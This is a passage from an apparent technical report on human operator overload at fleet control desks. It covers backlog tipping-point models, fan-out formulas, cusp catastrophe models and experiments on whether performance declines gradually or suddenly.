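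With the same numbers, a tipping point can appear between about one and 1.8 arrivals a minute. In that range, an operator without a controller may keep up for hours, but a long enough busy spell pushes x so high that tasks take longer than the gaps between arrivals, and the operator never catches up. Below that range, the operator recovers from any surge even without a controller. Above it, no schedule helps. The size of the benefit depends on the 61 seconds at the far end of the curve, though, and Savla and Frazzoli describe the experimental justification as "loose".

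The threshold rule has stronger support than the curve. *Stabilizing a Queue Subject to Action-Dependent Server Performance* (2019) proves that a threshold rule is still optimal in a related model that does not assume speed has a single peak. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019), a survey of such models, describes work on a second goal that matters more to staff, which is to keep the queue stable while the operator works the smallest possible share of the time.

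Savla and Frazzoli found, surprisingly, that for the same average amount of work per task, the maximum rate is higher when tasks vary in size. They infer that cutting a large job into equal pieces is the worst way to divide it. Planning a fleet desk around this result would be a mistake, because it concerns how many tasks get done in the long run. Passengers in stopped vehicles care about how long they wait, and in an ordinary queue more varied task lengths make the average wait longer.

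### When speed depends on the backlog

In Savla and Frazzoli's model, a list of 40 waiting vehicles affects the operator only by supplying more work. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, instead assume that unfinished work is itself a source of stress. Their source case is the Tenerife collision.

On 27 March 1977, a bomb attack closed the airport at Las Palmas, and two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am, diverted to Tenerife. The KLM crew wanted to get back to Amsterdam within their strict duty-hour limits. The runway was narrow for a 747, a cloud was drifting down it, and the transmissions from the tower were garbled and did not follow the usual form. Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, argued that each of these ordinary difficulties raised the KLM crew's arousal and took up some of their capacity to process information, so that they noticed less and communicated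 less clearly. The KLM captain began his take-off without clearance while the Pan Am aircraft, which had missed its turn-off in the poor visibility, was still on the runway. The collision killed 583 people.

Rudolph and Repenning translated Weick's account into a simulation model, then revised it against other disasters and research on stress. An interruption is an unexpected event that stops someone from completing a planned action, and the people in the model know how to deal with every interruption they get. Only the number is a problem. Four equations do the work:

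- Change in backlog per minute = arrival rate − completion rate
- Desired rate = backlog / target time
- Stress = desired rate / normal rate
- Completion rate = normal rate × effect of stress

The target time is how quickly the team wants to clear its backlog. For the KLM crew, Rudolph and Repenning set it at one minute. The effect of stress follows the Yerkes-Dodson law, so a little stress speeds people up and a lot slows them down. The completion rate counts only correct work, so an interruption that someone handles wrongly stays in the backlog.

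As long as the arrival rate is below the top of the curve, there are two backlog sizes at which people finish work as fast as it arrives. The lower one is a stable equilibrium. If a few extra interruptions come in, stress rises, people work faster and the backlog returns to where it was. The upper one is an unstable equilibrium, called the tipping point. A backlog just below it still shrinks, but once the backlog exceeds the tipping point, work arrives faster than people finish it, and the growing backlog slows them further.

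In the first simulations, the arrival rate rose for one minute and then returned to normal. The model absorbed a rise of 100 per cent. After a rise of 120 per cent, the completion rate improved briefly, then fell below the normal arrival rate at about the seventh minute, and the backlog grew without limit even though arrivals had returned to normal.

Rudolph and Repenning then let the arrival rate fluctuate. With a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the average, the simulated team coped. When they doubled the standard deviation and kept the average the same, the team ran normally for more than 50 minutes, then collapsed within a few minutes. They ran the simulation 1,000 times at each of twelve levels of fluctuation, and the average time to collapse fell steeply as the fluctuation grew. Even at the lowest level, survival times ranged from 78 to 15,000 minutes, so a long record without trouble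 is little evidence of how close a team has come to collapse.

Rudolph and Repenning established that a chain of familiar assumptions is enough to produce a sudden collapse without any unusual event. But this doesn't show that the KLM crew passed a tipping point. Their model was developed from the Tenerife case, so its agreement with that case doesn't test it, and Rudolph and Repenning give no minute-by-minute count of the crew's interruptions.

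### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from data. Let the normal rate be one request a minute and the target time five minutes, so that stress equals B/5, where B is the backlog. To keep the formula short, B includes the request in hand. For the effect of stress, take a simple curve that rises and then falls:

Completion rate = (B/5) × exp(1 − B/5) requests a minute

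The completion rate peaks at one request a minute when the backlog, B, is 5. It falls to 0.81 a minute with nine requests waiting, and to 0.20, or one request every five minutes, with 20 waiting. The two equilibria are the backlogs at which the completion rate equals the arrival rate. The distance between them is the margin, the extra backlog the team can take on before it reaches the tipping point.

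| Arrivals per minute | Average in the ordinary queue | Backlog settles near | Backlog tips near | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 11.9 | 10.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 19.0 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

At 0.6 arrivals a minute, a burst of 8 requests raises the backlog from 1.5 to 9.5. This is below the tipping point, so the backlog falls to 2 after about 26 minutes. A burst of 12 instead raises it from 1.5 to 13.5, which is above the tipping point. After roughly the same time, 20 requests are waiting and the operator is finishing one every five minutes, even though arrivals returned to normal after the burst.

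When the arrival rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9 a minute, the operator finishes 50% more requests and the backlog grows only from 1.5 to 3. The higher output hides a fall in the margin from 10.4 to 4.6. A burst of 8 requests, which the operator could absorb before, would now cause collapse. At one arrival a minute, the two equilibria meet at a backlog of 5 and no margin is left.

The margin also limits how long an operator can stop work. During a telephone call, for example, the backlog grows at the arrival rate, so the longest interruption the team can absorb is the margin divided by that rate. This is about 17 minutes at 0.6 arrivals a minute and about 5 minutes at 0.9. These figures give some support to Rudolph and Repenning's warning that a team advised to step back and rethink when events stop making sense may not have time to do so if it is near its tipping point. But if the situation really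 is new to the team, working faster on the wrong idea won't help either. Rudolph and Repenning suggest setting rules in advance, like the fixed hour at which climbers on Everest turn round, and following them without debate on the day.

The target time also has a large effect. If the operator aims to clear the backlog in ten minutes instead of five, every backlog in the table doubles and the margin at 0.6 arrivals a minute rises to almost 21, but vehicles wait longer on an ordinary day. In the model, a vehicle that can stand safely for ten minutes therefore helps protect the operator from overload, as well as protecting its passengers, provided the operator knows it can wait that long.

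These margins assume that requests otherwise arrive evenly. In practice, random variation uses up some of the margin, and the ordinary queue gives a rough idea of how much. At 0.6 arrivals a minute, it contains twelve or more requests about 0.2 per cent of the time. At 0.9, it contains eight or more 43 per cent of the time, so an operator with the curve in this example would probably tip before long even without a burst.

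### Estimating the inputs from logs

A control centre needs four facts about each request: when it arrived, when an operator opened it, when the operator closed it, and whether the same vehicle came back with the same problem. The last is easy to leave out. If a hurried operator closes ten requests and four return, the log should show six completions and link each returned request to the original. Without those links, the returned requests look like new demand.

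The arrival rate is the number of requests that arrive per minute, measured separately for quiet and busy periods. The backlog is the number of requests that have arrived minus the number that operators have correctly completed. To find out how speed depends on backlog, analysts can group the minutes of many shifts by backlog, then divide the correct completions in each group by the number of minutes in it. For example, if operators spent 200 minutes with a backlog of eight to ten requests and correctly completed 164 in that time, their rate at that backlog was 0.82 a minute.

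A horizontal line drawn at the arrival rate crosses the plotted rates at the two equilibria, and the distance between the crossings is the margin. Often there will be only one crossing. If the rate never drops back below the arrival rate in the data, one can conclude only that any tipping point lies above the largest backlog on record.

Large backlogs are rare in a well-run centre, so there is little data on how fast an operator works during one, which is when the estimate matters most. With 16 completions in 20 minutes of data instead of 200, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.6 and 1.0 a minute, given chance variation alone. If tasks arrive at 0.7 a minute, the backlog would grow at the first of these rates and shrink at the second. The missing data can be collected more safely in a simulator than in a live service.

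It is also hard to tell whether the backlog affects how fast the operator works. On the night of a flood, many vehicles stop and each one is difficult to help, so the log will show slow work at high backlog even if the backlog did not cause it. Comparing requests of the same type reduces this problem. The opposite error happens if a supervisor quietly helps whenever the list gets long, because the log then records two people's work as one operator's.

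### Why average utilization misses bursts

Staffing rules often set a ceiling on utilization. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Such a ceiling is a sensible first check, but a steady shift and one with a burst of work can have the same average utilization.

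Suppose two eight-hour shifts each bring 288 requests, an average of 0.6 a minute. In the first, the requests are independent. In the second, a power cut takes out the traffic lights in one district and 12 vehicles request help within a minute. If every request takes a minute of work, both shifts have a utilization of 60 per cent and pass the check, but only the second takes the operator in the worked example past the tipping point.

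A planner who assumes independent requests will also badly underestimate how often this happens. At an average of 0.6 requests a minute, the chance of 12 independent requests in any given minute is around one in 400 billion. The real chance is roughly the chance of a power cut. The theory described above doesn't help here, because Savla and Frazzoli say their results extend to random arrivals only if the gaps between arrivals are independent of each other.

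A team can check its log for clumped requests by counting the requests in every five-minute window. If requests are independent, the variance of the counts is about equal to their average, which is 3 at this arrival rate. A variance of 10 or 15 means that requests come in clumps. A daily rush hour also raises the variance, so the team needs to compare windows from the same time of day. It can then list the largest clumps of the past year and compare them with its margin.

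How quickly a clump arrives matters as well as its size. If the 12 extra requests arrive evenly over ten minutes, the operator in the worked example clears some of them as they come in, and the backlog peaks at about 10.6 before falling. The simplest way to check a real clump is to feed its arrival times into the equations minute by minute. The same calculation shows how much a short delay would help, for instance if the software could hold back the less urgent half of the requests for ten minutes.

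### How many vehicles one operator can supervise

Designers of robot teams usually ask a different question: how many machines can one person look after? The answer is called fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell give the usual formula:

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring performance back up. If a vehicle drives for 30 minutes between requests and each request takes 2 minutes to handle, fan-out is 16.

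Sixteen such vehicles need 32 minutes of attention every 32 minutes. The formula therefore gives the number of vehicles that keeps the operator busy all the time, with each request arriving just as the previous one ends. If the operator should be busy at most 70 per cent of the time, the number is 11. At Waymo's published ratio of about 43 vehicles per agent, with two minutes per request, every vehicle would have to go 84 minutes without help for the agent to keep up, even in this ideal case.

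Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the formula:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle waits when the operator is busy with others or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Three minutes of waiting reduces the number of vehicles the operator can handle from 16 to 7. In simulations of uncrewed aircraft, including waiting time cut the predicted number by up to 67 per cent, mostly because of problems that operators had not noticed. The prediction still fell by 36 per cent in a highly automated system where operators stepped in only for exceptions, which should have removed most of the queueing. The researchers present the result as an upper limit, and it would be wrong to assign operators that many vehicles.

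The inputs to the formula are hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress by itself. These times were much longer than those they saw when people operated the robot, because people redirected it early when they spotted a dead end ahead, or gave it shorter goals because they didn't trust it. Olsen and Wood got better results by measuring activity time, the time from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command, and dividing that by interaction time.

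They also argue that interaction time should grow with the number of robots, because checking them and switching between them takes longer. If so, the two minutes in the example would be too low for 16 vehicles, even if it is accurate for an operator with three. Waiting time depends on the number of vehicles in the same way, so a designer can't measure it in a small fleet and use it to size a large one.

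Fan-out leaves out most of what determines how much extra load a team can absorb. It uses averages, treats the machines as identical and independent, and ignores any existing backlog. Two fleets with a fan-out of 16 can perform very differently when five vehicles need attention at once. The formula is useful for ruling out a plan that fails even on average, and for showing whether a better interface or a more capable vehicle would free more of the operator's time.

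### How far to trust the numbers

The shape of the curve is the biggest assumption. The Yerkes-Dodson law comes from experiments that gave mice in a maze electric shocks of different strengths. Critics dispute whether the result holds elsewhere and point out that researchers have applied it to so many things, from anxiety to reward, that its terms have become vague. Rudolph and Repenning reply that the contrary studies mostly concern stress over weeks or months, and that studies of work under severe time pressure tend to support the curve. Their model doesn't settle whether people's performance drops suddenly as load rises, so experiments need to test this.

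A tipping point exists only if the completion rate falls below the arrival rate as the backlog grows. Rudolph and Repenning claim that one exists whenever a growing backlog eventually reduces performance, which is too strong because the completion rate may level off before it falls that far. Suppose the operator in the worked example never drops below 0.7 requests a minute, however many are waiting. At 0.6 arrivals a minute there is then no tipping point, and every surge eventually clears. At 0.9 the tipping point stays at 7.7. Savla and Frazzoli's curve also levels off, at 61 seconds a task. The most valuable number for a designer to measure is therefore the rate at which a swamped operator still works, because in this model a team whose arrivals stay below that rate has no tipping point.

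Tasks also differ in how much work they take, so Rudolph and Repenning count the mental steps needed to resolve interruptions rather than the interruptions themselves. For an experienced controller, a routine aircraft adds a few steps and one with a severe mechanical fault adds many. A fleet desk could do something similar by weighting each type of request by the median time it takes on a quiet day.

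People also change how they work when overloaded. Rudolph and Repenning list responses that include skipping items, dealing with the important ones first, handling several as a group and glossing over details. They argue that such strategies move the tipping point further away without removing it. Adding staff also moves it further away, but less than proportionally, because coordination adds steps. A curve estimated from last year's logs reflects how the team worked then, and a new interface or team leader may shift it.

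There is little evidence that these models describe real operators. Frazzoli and Savla (2012), in *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*, claim only "preliminary empirical evidence" that their approach suits people. Jafari, Zaeri and colleagues (2019), in *Human-based dynamics of mental workload in complicated systems*, compared a different simulation model with workload ratings from 12 metro drivers, who drove a 20-minute stretch of a Tehran line in a simulator. The simulated workload closely followed the drivers' average ratings. But both feedback loops in that model counteract disturbances (balancing loops), and the drivers' workload stayed under control throughout, so the comparison is not evidence for or against a tipping point.

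Newer simulation work leaves the same gap. *Conceptual qualitative system dynamics model for simulation of perceived workload* (Tran, Ruppert and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more detailed model of factory workers, with separate physical and mental loads and a personal profile for each worker. Its output agrees with patterns reported in other studies, but this is a weak test because the model was built from the same literature. Tran and colleagues call for experiments and clinical trials to strengthen the links between the model's parts. A direct test of the margin would keep the normal arrival rate fixed, add bursts of different sizes, and record whether the backlog came back down after each one. None of these studies did that. Until someone does, a calculated margin is safer for comparing two designs under the same assumptions than for deciding how many vehicles to assign to an operator.

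## Judging whether breakdown will be gradual or sudden

A calculated margin depends on how an operator's performance changes as load rises, and psychologists disagree about whether it declines gradually or drops suddenly. If the decline is gradual, a control centre can notice the first late answers and send help, but if it is sudden, those answers may mean that performance has already collapsed.

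### Two predictions

Hancock and Warm thought the boundaries between their zones might be "catastrophe cusps", where a small rise in demand causes a large loss. The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) summarises their model as one of progressive failure. The two descriptions are compatible because each successive loss could be abrupt.

Hockey expected a gradual decline. His theory, outlined in 1cademy's short study note *Compensatory Control Model*, has two levels of control. An automatic level handles familiar work under low stress. When an "effort monitor" detects more demand than that level can meet, a higher level adds effort to protect the main task. Effort is limited, so a long period of intense stress may exhaust it.

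According to Hockey, people who run short of effort protect their main goal and neglect secondary ones. An overloaded fleet operator keeps answering stopped vehicles but writes shorter notes, then stops checking whether vehicles got through, then stops marking closed streets. Each loss is small, so overall performance declines gradually. Like the extra effort itself, these losses are latent decrements because they don't show up in the main result.

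Predictions of gradual and sudden breakdown are harder to tell apart than they first appear. An operator can keep answering requests at the same rate while giving up everything else, and the rate can then fall steeply once there is nothing left to give up. A manager who tracks only answered requests would see a sudden decline, even if a colleague at the next desk had seen it happen gradually.

### Szalma and Teo's test

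Few researchers have tested the 1989 model directly. Hancock and Caird had people click on a sequence of shrinking circles. Longer sequences and faster shrinking worsened performance and raised workload, but they did not analyse how performance and workload changed in relation to each other. Szalma and Teo later set out to do that with 318 psychology students.

The students watched two-digit numbers on a screen and pressed the space bar when the digits were equal or differed by one, as in 99 or 54. Each student worked at one of four rates, from 8 to 20 events a minute, and monitored one, two, four and eight displays in separate 12-minute sessions. After each session they rated their workload and stress. The table gives the share of targets they detected, with average workload out of 100 in brackets.

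| Events per minute | 1 display | 2 displays | 4 displays | 8 displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% (23) | 89% (30) | 87% (34) | 55% (53) |
| 12 | 93% (25) | 88% (29) | 75% (37) | 51% (51) |
| 16 | 90% (27) | 86% (31) | 74% (39) | 49% (52) |
| 20 | 88% (30) | 76% (37) | 63% (44) | 28% (56) |

Szalma and Teo found a sudden fall only with eight displays, and only in accuracy. Detection slipped from 55 to 49 per cent as the rate doubled from 8 to 16 events a minute, then dropped to 28 per cent at 20. Accuracy declined in a straight line with one display, and held fairly steady with two until the highest rate.

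Discomfort rose gradually, as Hockey would expect, and the ratings did not indicate that accuracy would suddenly fall. Between 16 and 20 events a minute, students with eight displays lost 21 percentage points of accuracy while their workload rating rose by 4. Students with four displays lost 11 points and reported a slightly larger rise in workload. The event rate and the number of displays multiplied each other's effect on accuracy, but their effects on workload were additive.

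The predicted order, in which comfort declines before performance, did not appear either. Szalma and Teo thought it unlikely that all their conditions had been too hard to show it, because students in the easiest condition detected 95 per cent of targets and reported little workload or distress. They concluded that the order may depend on the task, and that some zones may be so narrow that they practically vanish. Designers therefore can't count on operators feeling strained before they start to make mistakes.

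Response speed helps to explain the pattern. Students answered faster as events came faster, and with eight displays their typical time for a correct detection fell from 2.05 to 1.62 seconds. Correct detections per second of response time rose until about 16 events a minute, then declined. Szalma and Teo interpret this using Norman and Bobrow's (1975) distinction between resource-limited performance, which more effort would improve, and data-limited performance, where the available information sets the ceiling. In their view, working harder improved performance until about 16 events a minute, after which the students had no way left to compensate.

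The design of the task may have produced part of this fall. Each set of digits stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, which a pilot study had found to be the minimum for scanning all eight displays. At 20 events a minute, the next set appeared half a second later, so a student who fell behind had almost no time to catch up. The number of targets was also the same at every rate, so targets made up about 42 per cent of events at the slowest rate but only 17 per cent at the fastest. People tend to miss targets more often when they are rare.

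More importantly, the fall from 49 to 28 per cent is a difference between two groups of about 80 students. Each student worked at only one rate, so none of them went through the fall. The experiment also tested only four rates, which is too few to distinguish a steep but gradual decline from a sudden one. It shows that average accuracy can drop sharply when two kinds of demand are both high, but it is much weaker evidence that an individual's performance drops suddenly.

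### The cusp model

The cusp catastrophe model describes how gradual changes in conditions can produce either a smooth change or a jump. It comes from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that René Thom developed and Christopher Zeeman popularised in the 1970s. If we write it so that a higher workload lowers performance, the equation is

dy/dt = by − y³ − a

Here y is performance and a is workload, each measured from a midpoint, so negative values are below the midpoint. The second control variable, b, determines whether performance changes smoothly or jumps. Performance stops changing when the right-hand side equals zero, which happens at three values of y if 27a² is less than 4b³. The highest and lowest values are stable, but performance moves away from the middle one.

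The student thesis *Stochastic Catastrophe Theory Applications in the Social Sciences* (Cernevicius, 2022) works through an example with *b* at 0.5, though with the sign of *a* reversed. In the table below, workload rises slowly from the top row to the bottom, then falls slowly back to the top.

| Workload (a) | Performance while workload rises | Performance while workload falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
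| −0.1 | 0.79 | −0.57 |
| 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | −0.79 |
| 0.2 | −0.86 | −0.86 |

As workload (a) rises, performance declines gently until a reaches about 0.136. The upper stable level then disappears, and performance drops from 0.41 to −0.82. The lower level is still stable at 0.13, so workload has to fall below −0.136 before performance jumps back up. This dependence on past workload is called hysteresis. With b at −0.5, there is no jump, and performance follows the same path whether workload rises or falls.

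With hysteresis, a small cut in workload may not reverse a collapse. Suppose an operator at a fleet desk copes with up to 30 requests an hour, collapses at 31, and recovers only when the rate falls below 20. A supervisor who then cuts the rate by two or three requests an hour would see no improvement and might conclude that workload was not the problem. Such a collapse happens in the backlog model only if unfinished work has built up, but in the cusp model it can happen with nothing waiting.

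Stephen Guastello, a psychologist at Marquette University, compares workload to a weight on a beam. A stiff beam keeps its shape until it snaps, while an elastic one bends early and survives. The weight corresponds to *a*, and stiffness to *b*. In people, stiffness might mean following the standard procedure in every case, which protects quality until unusual cases accumulate. A more flexible person might rearrange the work instead.

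Guastello uses the same equation for fatigue, with different variables. Here b is the amount of work already done, since people who have done little have little reason to change, and a is an ability that can compensate for the tired one. In a 1987 study of labourers, those with stronger legs lost less arm strength over about two hours of mill work.

Some evidence for hysteresis comes from researchers who were not testing the cusp model. Guastello describes an experiment by Jansen and co-workers in which people drove while responding to police radio calls. Their workload went from low to high and back to low. Their performance became erratic under high workload, and some of the disturbance persisted after the workload dropped. This fits a cusp, but tiredness or slow recovery from stress would produce much the same pattern.

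### Guastello's experiments

*Catastrophe Models for Cognitive Workload and Fatigue* (Guastello, 2014) summarises six studies. Each tests workload and fatigue with separate cusp models in the same experiment, because the two are hard to tell apart and people also improve with practice.

In *Cusp Catastrophe Models for Cognitive Workload and Fatigue in a Verbally Cued Pictorial Memory Task*, Guastello, Boeh and colleagues (2012) asked about 130 students to match picture cards to riddles. In the first session, each student played alone for 50 minutes with the cards face up. In the second, most played against another student with the cards face down. Some could win extra course credit, and some had a limit of 90 seconds a turn. The cusp model for workload used the course-credit prize as the load and the student's anxiety as the bifurcation factor, b, and including the time limit did not improve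 the model.

Guastello, Malon and colleagues (2014) studied a task closer to supervisory work in *Catastrophe Models for Cognitive Workload and Fatigue in a Vigilance Dual Task*. Alone or in pairs, 141 students watched a simulated security camera at three speeds while doing a jigsaw puzzle. Speed and frustration had the expected effects in the workload model. Students who began with the fastest display showed less fatigue, which the researchers took as a reason to vary the speed in training.

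In the largest experiment, reported in *Cusp Catastrophe Models for Cognitive Workload and Fatigue in Teams*, Guastello, Correro and Marra (2019) organised 360 students into 44 groups to play a board game about an emergency. In each group, a team of three, four, seven or eight defended a town against one or two opponents who played monsters. The teams played up to three games in each of two sessions. Turns were limited to 90 seconds in both sessions for 28 groups and only in the second session for the other 16.

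In the table, each figure is the share of variation that a model explained. The linear figure is the best one reported.

| Experiment and outcome | Cusp model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Picture cards, workload | 53% | 13% |
| Picture cards, fatigue | 52% | 59% |
| Teams, workload, monsters killed | 51% | 30% |
| Teams, workload, points scored | 0% | 21% |
| Teams, fatigue, monsters killed | 49% | 10% |
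| Teams, fatigue, points scored | 59% | 7% |

The cusp model has the better figure in four of the six rows. In the picture-card task, practice outweighed fatigue, so scores rose sharply and a straight line fit better. For the teams, the workload model worked for the number of monsters killed but failed for points, though both measures came from the same games. It also failed when Guastello and colleagues compared one session with the next.

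The experimenters had expected team size, the number of opponents and the time limit to act as load, but none of these had an effect in the team workload model. The students' own workload ratings did have an effect, but the students gave them after the games, and the composite used for b included a question about how successful they had been. Teams that had killed more monsters would naturally rate their success higher, so treating this rating as a cause of the result would be circular.

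The team experiment also did not show how to recognise a rigid team in advance. Guastello and colleagues measured anxiety, emotional intelligence, coping style and problem-solving ability, and none of these improved the workload model. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, did improve the fatigue model. These results do not support choosing operators by personality test to avoid sudden failures.

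### Objections to fitting cusps to behaviour

Critics attacked catastrophe theory soon after Zeeman applied it to subjects such as war and stock-market crashes. Cernevicius reports several of their objections, including those of Sussmann and Zahler (1978). Zeeman's examples were conceptual and had little quantitative support. The original theory is also deterministic, although behaviour involves a lot of randomness. Researchers also tended to choose the control variables to suit the case.

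Guastello answers the first objection by fitting equations to data and comparing them with competing linear models. Other researchers have answered the second with versions of the theory that include randomness, though Cernevicius thinks these are still hard to use and suit only a few cases in the social sciences.

The third objection still has force. Anxiety mattered in the picture-card experiment but not in an earlier one by the same group. Guastello and colleagues had suggested before the picture-card experiment that anxiety could matter when people compete or interact, and the result fitted that idea. But everyone in the workload analysis was competing, so the analysis can't show that competition made the difference. If the variable behind b can change from task to task, a failed prediction is weak evidence against the model.

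A further problem affects the fit figures themselves. For fatigue, and for workload in the picture-card task, Guastello's method predicts the change between two scores, partly from the first score. A low first score leaves more room to rise, and a high one more room to fall, even if the scores are random. If two sets of scores have equal spread, the first score alone explains this share of the change:

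(1 − r) / 2

where r is the correlation between the two sets. If they are unrelated, r is zero and the share is 50 per cent. In the team experiment, scores in the first and third games did not correlate. Explaining 49 per cent of the change in monsters killed is therefore about what one would expect from random scores. The 59 per cent for points is somewhat better.

The linear models lack this advantage. One predicts the change in score without using the first score. The other uses the first score but predicts the second score instead of the change, so its percentage measures something different. The workload model for teams within a session has a related flaw, because it predicts a transformed version of each score from powers of that same score.

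Besides good fit, Guastello and colleagues require statistically significant effects from the cubed score and from the variable in the role of b, and they reported when a model failed that test. The test is useful, but the regression has no separate term for the uncubed first score, so the cubed term can pick up a linear effect of that score. In a game with one opponent, a team killed either no monsters or one, and with only two possible scores, a curve and a straight line fit equally well.

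A fairer comparison would give both models the same first score and test how well each predicts the same outcome in new data. A stronger test would raise and then lower each person's load in small steps and check whether performance at a given load depends on the direction of change. The cusp model clearly describes one way to fail, but the evidence that people fail this way will remain weak until someone runs such tests with operators.

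### How averages hide jumps

Suppose five operators each answer 95 per cent of requests correctly until they reach a personal limit, then drop at once to 30 per cent. Their limits are 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 requests an hour. As the request rate rises past each limit, the team's average accuracy falls from 95 to 82, 69, 56, 43 and 30 per cent. A chart of the average shows a steady decline, although each operator's accuracy dropped suddenly.

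Szalma and Teo found a gradual rise in discomfort, but a reviewer raised the possibility that it could have come from students who each crossed a threshold at a different point. They saw no such pattern in the individual data, but did not rule it out. Their design made it hard to check whether a student's discomfort jumped as the rate rose, because each student worked at only one rate.

Averaging over time can also hide a sudden breakdown. If an operator works normally for 40 minutes and then handles almost nothing for 20, the hourly average shows only a moderate loss. Plotting each operator's results minute by minute makes the drop easier to see. Two clusters with little in between may indicate sudden jumps in performance, but they can also appear because the log mixes easy requests with hard ones.

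Conversely, a pass mark can make a gradual decline look sudden. Suppose an operator takes 100 seconds per answer at one load, then 110, 119 and 125 as the load increases. Response time rises gradually, but if answers count as late after 120 seconds, the share of late answers jumps from zero to 100 per cent at the last step. The team experiment may have this problem, since a monster is either killed or not, while points build up. A control centre should therefore record how late each answer was, as well as whether it was late.

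### Choosing which shape to plan for

The evidence doesn't allow a designer to calculate the shape in advance, but some features of the work point one way or the other.

| Feature of the work | Shape to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Information disappears, or an answer becomes useless, after a fixed time | Sudden, once the operator falls behind | Consistent with Szalma and Teo's hardest condition |
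| Events speed up while the number of things to watch also grows | Sudden in accuracy, with little warning from workload ratings | The same experiment |
| The operator must follow a fixed order or procedure | Sudden, after a period of normal results | The beam comparison, with little direct evidence |
| Unfinished work creates more work | Sudden, possibly long after the surge | Simulations of backlog |
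| The operator can postpone or drop secondary tasks | Gradual for the whole job, but possibly steep for the main task at the end | Hockey's theory |
| Extra time or effort still improves the answer | Gradual | The distinction between resource-limited and data-limited work |

One job can include both tasks that tolerate delay and tasks that don't. A fleet operator who helps a parked vehicle can take an extra minute without much harm, so delays in that work will probably grow gradually. An operator approving a manoeuvre in moving traffic may have only ten seconds. If the same operator handles both kinds of request, the designer should judge each separately, then ask what happens to the urgent one when the operator is busy with the other.

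If the designer wrongly assumes a gradual decline, help comes too late. Suppose a control centre calls in a second operator when 5 per cent of answers are late, and that person needs ten minutes to get ready. By the time help starts, the share of late answers might be 10 per cent in a gradual decline but 60 per cent in a sudden one. If the first operator also shows hysteresis, sharing out the newest requests won't be enough, and the second operator will have to take over much more of the work.

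Wrongly assuming a sudden fall causes more ordinary problems. The company employs more operators than it needs, or assigns each of them fewer vehicles than they could handle. Software that takes work away from an operator as soon as load passes a fixed limit will interrupt people who were still coping, and each handover will add work. After a year without a collapse, managers may also remove the extra staff as a waste, even if they were needed.

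Wrongly expecting a gradual decline rarely costs the same as wrongly expecting a sudden collapse. Suppose an extra operator costs $400 a shift and a collapse costs $80,000 in blocked roads and stranded passengers. The extra operator is worth paying for if they prevent more than one collapse in 200 shifts. Without records of overloaded shifts, a team can't rule out a collapse rate that high. Where a failure could injure someone or block a road for hours, it makes sense to plan for a sudden collapse until individual records show a gradual decline. For shift reports and other work that can wait, a designer can assume a gradual decline and correct the assumption later with little harm.

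## Detecting overload before performance falls

If a second operator needs ten minutes to get ready, the control centre has to call that person before the first operator's answers are late. Counting correct answers won't show when to call, because the first operator can keep the count steady by working harder until they have little spare capacity left.

Oron-Gilad, Szalma and colleagues (2008), in *The Workload and Performance Relationship in the Real World*, see the same weakness in statistical process control, a standard way for managers to monitor output. A control centre therefore needs to measure workload, or something that changes with it, as well as results.

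### When workload and performance disagree

Workload and performance can each rise, hold or fall. In an association, performance changes as expected, falling when workload rises or rising when workload falls. In a dissociation, both rise or both fall. In an insensitivity, one changes and the other doesn't. Oron-Gilad and colleagues arrange these combinations in a grid. The version below adds what each might mean at a fleet desk.

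| | Performance falls | Performance holds | Performance improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Workload rises** | Association: effort no longer covers the demand | Insensitivity: effort is protecting the results | Dissociation: extra effort is paying off |
| **Workload holds** | Insensitivity: the operator hasn't noticed the decline, or is already at full effort | No change | Insensitivity: practice or a better tool is helping |
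| **Workload falls** | Dissociation: the operator may have given up | Insensitivity: the same results have become easier to achieve | Association: the pressure has eased |

An early warning would come from the top middle cell of the grid, where results are still good but achieving them takes a greater strain. Oron-Gilad and colleagues interpret Hancock and Warm's model as a path that passes through this cell before results fall and ends at the bottom left. Szalma and Teo's experiment did not show that order.

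Oron-Gilad and colleagues looked for these patterns in 62 police officers at a night shooting exercise. The officers rated their workload after each of four tasks. They hit the target with 76 per cent of shots in the warm-up, 66 per cent when they also had to handle a flashlight, and 58 per cent when they ran between barrels. Workload rose as accuracy fell across these tasks, which is an association. With small metal targets, workload rose without a corresponding change in accuracy. The officers may have protected their accuracy by trying harder, but the scoring also differed. They kept firing at each metal target until they hit it twice in a row, and they could hear whether each shot had hit.

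Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, give a reason for some disagreements between workload ratings and performance. In three experiments, ratings were more sensitive than performance to the number of tasks people were doing at once, and less sensitive to competition between tasks for the same mental resources. A fleet operator with five easy jobs open may therefore report more workload than one with two jobs that both require close reading, even if the second operator is making more mistakes.

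### Ratings and secondary tasks

The four main kinds of measure differ in how soon they give a reading, how much they disturb the work, and how they go wrong.

| Measure | Delay | Intrusiveness | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Until the task or shift ends | Interrupts the work if the operator fills it in earlier | People rate different things, or don't notice their own decline |
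| Secondary task | Seconds to a couple of minutes | Adds a job | The operator may ignore the extra job for other reasons |
| Physiological signals | Seconds to minutes | Ranges from a camera to a cap of electrodes | Signals differ between people, tasks and days |
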